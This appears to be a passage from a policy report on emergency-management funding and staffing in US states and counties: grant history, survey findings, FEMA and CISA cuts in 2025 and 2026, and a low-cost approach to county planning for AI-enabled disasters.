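Congress provided emergency money during the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and the Zika outbreak of 2016, but the Zika money took more than seven months to arrive. While Congress debated it, federal officials took about $44 million from the preparedness grant to pay for the Zika response, so states with few Zika cases lost money for their own planners. A health department can use a one-year emergency grant to buy test kits, but such a grant is a poor way to hire staff, because experienced epidemiologists usually want jobs that last longer.

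Funding cuts left health departments with fewer people to trace infections and run testing sites in the first weeks of COVID-19, when they could not hire and train staff quickly even with extra money. Higher funding would not have stopped the pandemic, and some countries that spent heavily on preparedness also suffered badly.

The health grant shrank but survived for more than two decades, whereas the cyber grant had an end date from the start. For AI, a modest permanent fund might help states more than a large temporary one. For example, $20 million a year for ten years could pay for two specialists in each state, who could keep revising their plans as models improved. States would be more likely to spend a single payment of $200 million on equipment and consultants.

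### Who would do the planning

The consulting firm Deloitte (2025) and the professional association of state and territorial emergency management agencies surveyed the 55 agencies between October 2024 and March 2025, and 42 responded. Agencies most often named funding as their biggest challenge (64%). All 36 agencies that answered a question about their income received the Emergency Management Performance Grant. About a quarter of those that answered another question put no state money into programmes of their own.

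Deloitte reports that agencies spend 5% of their time on mitigation and would prefer to spend 44%. It puts the rest of their time at 44% on preparedness, 44% on recovery and 7% on response. However, these percentages may be the shares of directors who said each activity took up most of their time. They match whole numbers of the 41 agencies that answered (2 for mitigation, 18 each for preparedness and recovery, and 3 for response), and the preferred figures fit the same pattern. On either reading, mitigation gets much less attention than directors would like.

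When asked what stood in the way, 89% of respondents cited staff shortages, 78% cited funding and 72% cited new disasters. Agencies that want larger budgets have an incentive to stress their shortages, but the answers are plausible. Most respondents (92%) had experienced a cyberattack in the previous five years. They were less confident of protecting people against a cyberattack than against floods or strong winds.

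County offices have much less slack. Suppose the invented county's emergency manager also runs the fire service and has half a working year, or about 1,000 hours, for emergency management. If she spent 5% of that time on mitigation, she would have 50 hours to update the flood maps, manage the home buyouts and meet the utilities. Writing a competitive grant application could take most of those hours. She may also have no full-time IT specialist to help her. State chief information officers raised the same concern about small jurisdictions in StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026).

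Even state agencies can depend on one person. One state had difficulty submitting its cyber grant application after its grants specialist left, because FEMA's system allowed only one person to submit it. Counties are more vulnerable, since the person who leaves may be the office's only employee.

### Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026

Federal support shrank soon after Deloitte's survey, just as the federal government was asking states to take on more of the work. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending its BRIC grant programme. Twenty states sued, and in December a judge ruled the termination unlawful. FEMA still gave no timetable for restarting the programme, so in March 2026 the judge ordered the agency to open a new grant round within 21 days. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) notes that the ruling does not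 require FEMA to award any particular grant.

By late March 2026, FEMA had committed only 21.6% of the $4.6 billion in projects it had selected between 2020 and 2023. For the 2023 round, the share was 3.9%. The cancellation can't explain all of the shortfall, because FEMA had committed only about half the money even for the 2020 round. But it made waiting riskier, and communities cut back projects they had planned for years (Brey, 2026, *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*). A county that has lost a flood project this way will be reluctant to spend months applying for funding for an AI project.

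FEMA also lost staff. GAO found that the agency had cut staff without considering the effect on future disaster response and had no strategic plan for the workforce it needed (Newhouse 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). In September a federal judge ruled that the Department of Homeland Security had "unlawfully ordered" FEMA to halve its staff. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin defended a smaller workforce and pointed to investments in technology (Heckman 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*).

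FEMA is more optimistic, reporting that it entered the 2026 hurricane season with nearly 20,000 trained people it could deploy, including more than 5,500 immediately. Those figures are reassuring for a hurricane, but they are little indication of whether anyone is free to review a county's plan or explain a threat assessment. Although it is now a smaller agency, FEMA has also been taking over several programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which matter for AI-enabled attacks. They include BioWatch, which monitors the air for biological agents in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

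CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That September it ended its agreement with the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, an information-sharing centre that had given free monitoring and other help to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators. StateScoop reported that the nonprofit planned to charge governments according to their IT budgets. CISA still offers some free tools and services directly.

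FEMA at first barred states from spending cyber grants on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it clarified that states could buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that the grants can pay for membership too, so a county should check the current rule before applying. FEMA also stopped requiring the yearly self-assessment, although it may choose a replacement. Without one, federal officials will find it harder to tell whether the cyber grant improved anything.

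California's decision to pay for its public bodies' membership makes sense because a warning network depends on its smallest members. If a rural water district drops out to save the fee, it stops receiving warnings, and the other members stop hearing about attacks on it. Other states could copy California, but those with tight budgets may not, which would leave gaps in the network where defences are fewest. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June to restore the federal money and wrote to every governor to ask for support (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*).

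### What an hour on AI costs

A serious objection to planning for AI at all is that it takes a county manager's time away from floods and fires. In Deloitte's survey, 71% of directors put flooding among their top three concerns, compared with 31% for cyberattacks. The manager's river will certainly flood again, and she already knows which forty houses to buy out. If an AI project delayed those buyouts by a year and the river flooded that spring, the delay would do real and visible harm.

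However, the first few hours spent on a neglected hazard are usually more useful than a few more on a familiar one. A county that has worked on its flood plan for twenty years may gain little from another afternoon on it. If it spent that afternoon planning for an AI-enabled disaster, it could learn that nobody knows how to run the pumps by hand. This argument supports only a small amount of work on AI, because it gets weaker with every hour.

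The choice is easier if a measure also helps in ordinary disasters. Suppose it costs $30,000 a year to train enough people to run the pumps by hand, and that they would prevent $3 million in losses if an attacker disabled the controls. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Judged by attacks alone, the training pays for itself only if the yearly chance of an attack is at least:

$30,000 ÷ $3,000,000 = 1%

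Now suppose a flood or ice storm also disables the controls once every 25 years, and that the crews would save $500,000 each time. That is worth $20,000 a year on average, so attacks have to justify only the remaining $10,000:

$10,000 ÷ $3,000,000 = about 0.33%

The training is now worth its cost if the county expects at least one attack every 300 years, rather than one every 100. If the training's benefits in storms alone justified its cost, officials who disagree completely about AI could still agree on it. The table lists measures that work in both kinds of disaster and how planners might adapt each one for an AI scenario.

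| Measure | In a flood or fire | In an AI-enabled disaster | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running pumps by hand | Water or lightning damages the controls | An intruder keeps returning to the controls | Train enough people for days, not one shift |
| Radios and paper contact lists | Phone towers burn or lose power | Email fails and callers may be impostors | Add a way to check who is speaking |
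| Generators | A storm cuts the power | An attack or a containment order cuts it | Store more fuel |
| Mutual aid | Crews come from the next county | The next county may be a victim too | Add a distant partner that uses different software |
| Air filters and masks | Smoke drifts in from a wildfire | An airborne disease spreads | Choose filters and masks that suit both |

Almost any purchase can look useful for an AI-enabled disaster, so officials should ask what they would buy differently because of the AI scenario. If a county would buy a generator anyway but wants a larger fuel tank because of that scenario, officials need to use the scenario to justify only the extra cost of the larger tank.

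Some preparation, such as finding out who can order a data centre to shut down or how to verify a containment order, helps only with AI-enabled disasters. This work takes staff time more than money, and a state can do most of it once for all its counties. If 3,000 counties each spent 40 hours on it, the total would be 120,000 hours. The total would fall to 32,000 hours if 50 states each spent 400 hours and every county then spent four hours adapting its state's work. A county with a large data centre would need more than four hours, but most counties would not.

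The invented county's manager might then spend about 20 hours a year, or 2% of her time, on planning for AI-enabled disasters. She could use four of those hours to adapt the state's guidance and the other 16 to arrange the night of hand-operated pumping, which she would want to do before the next flood anyway.
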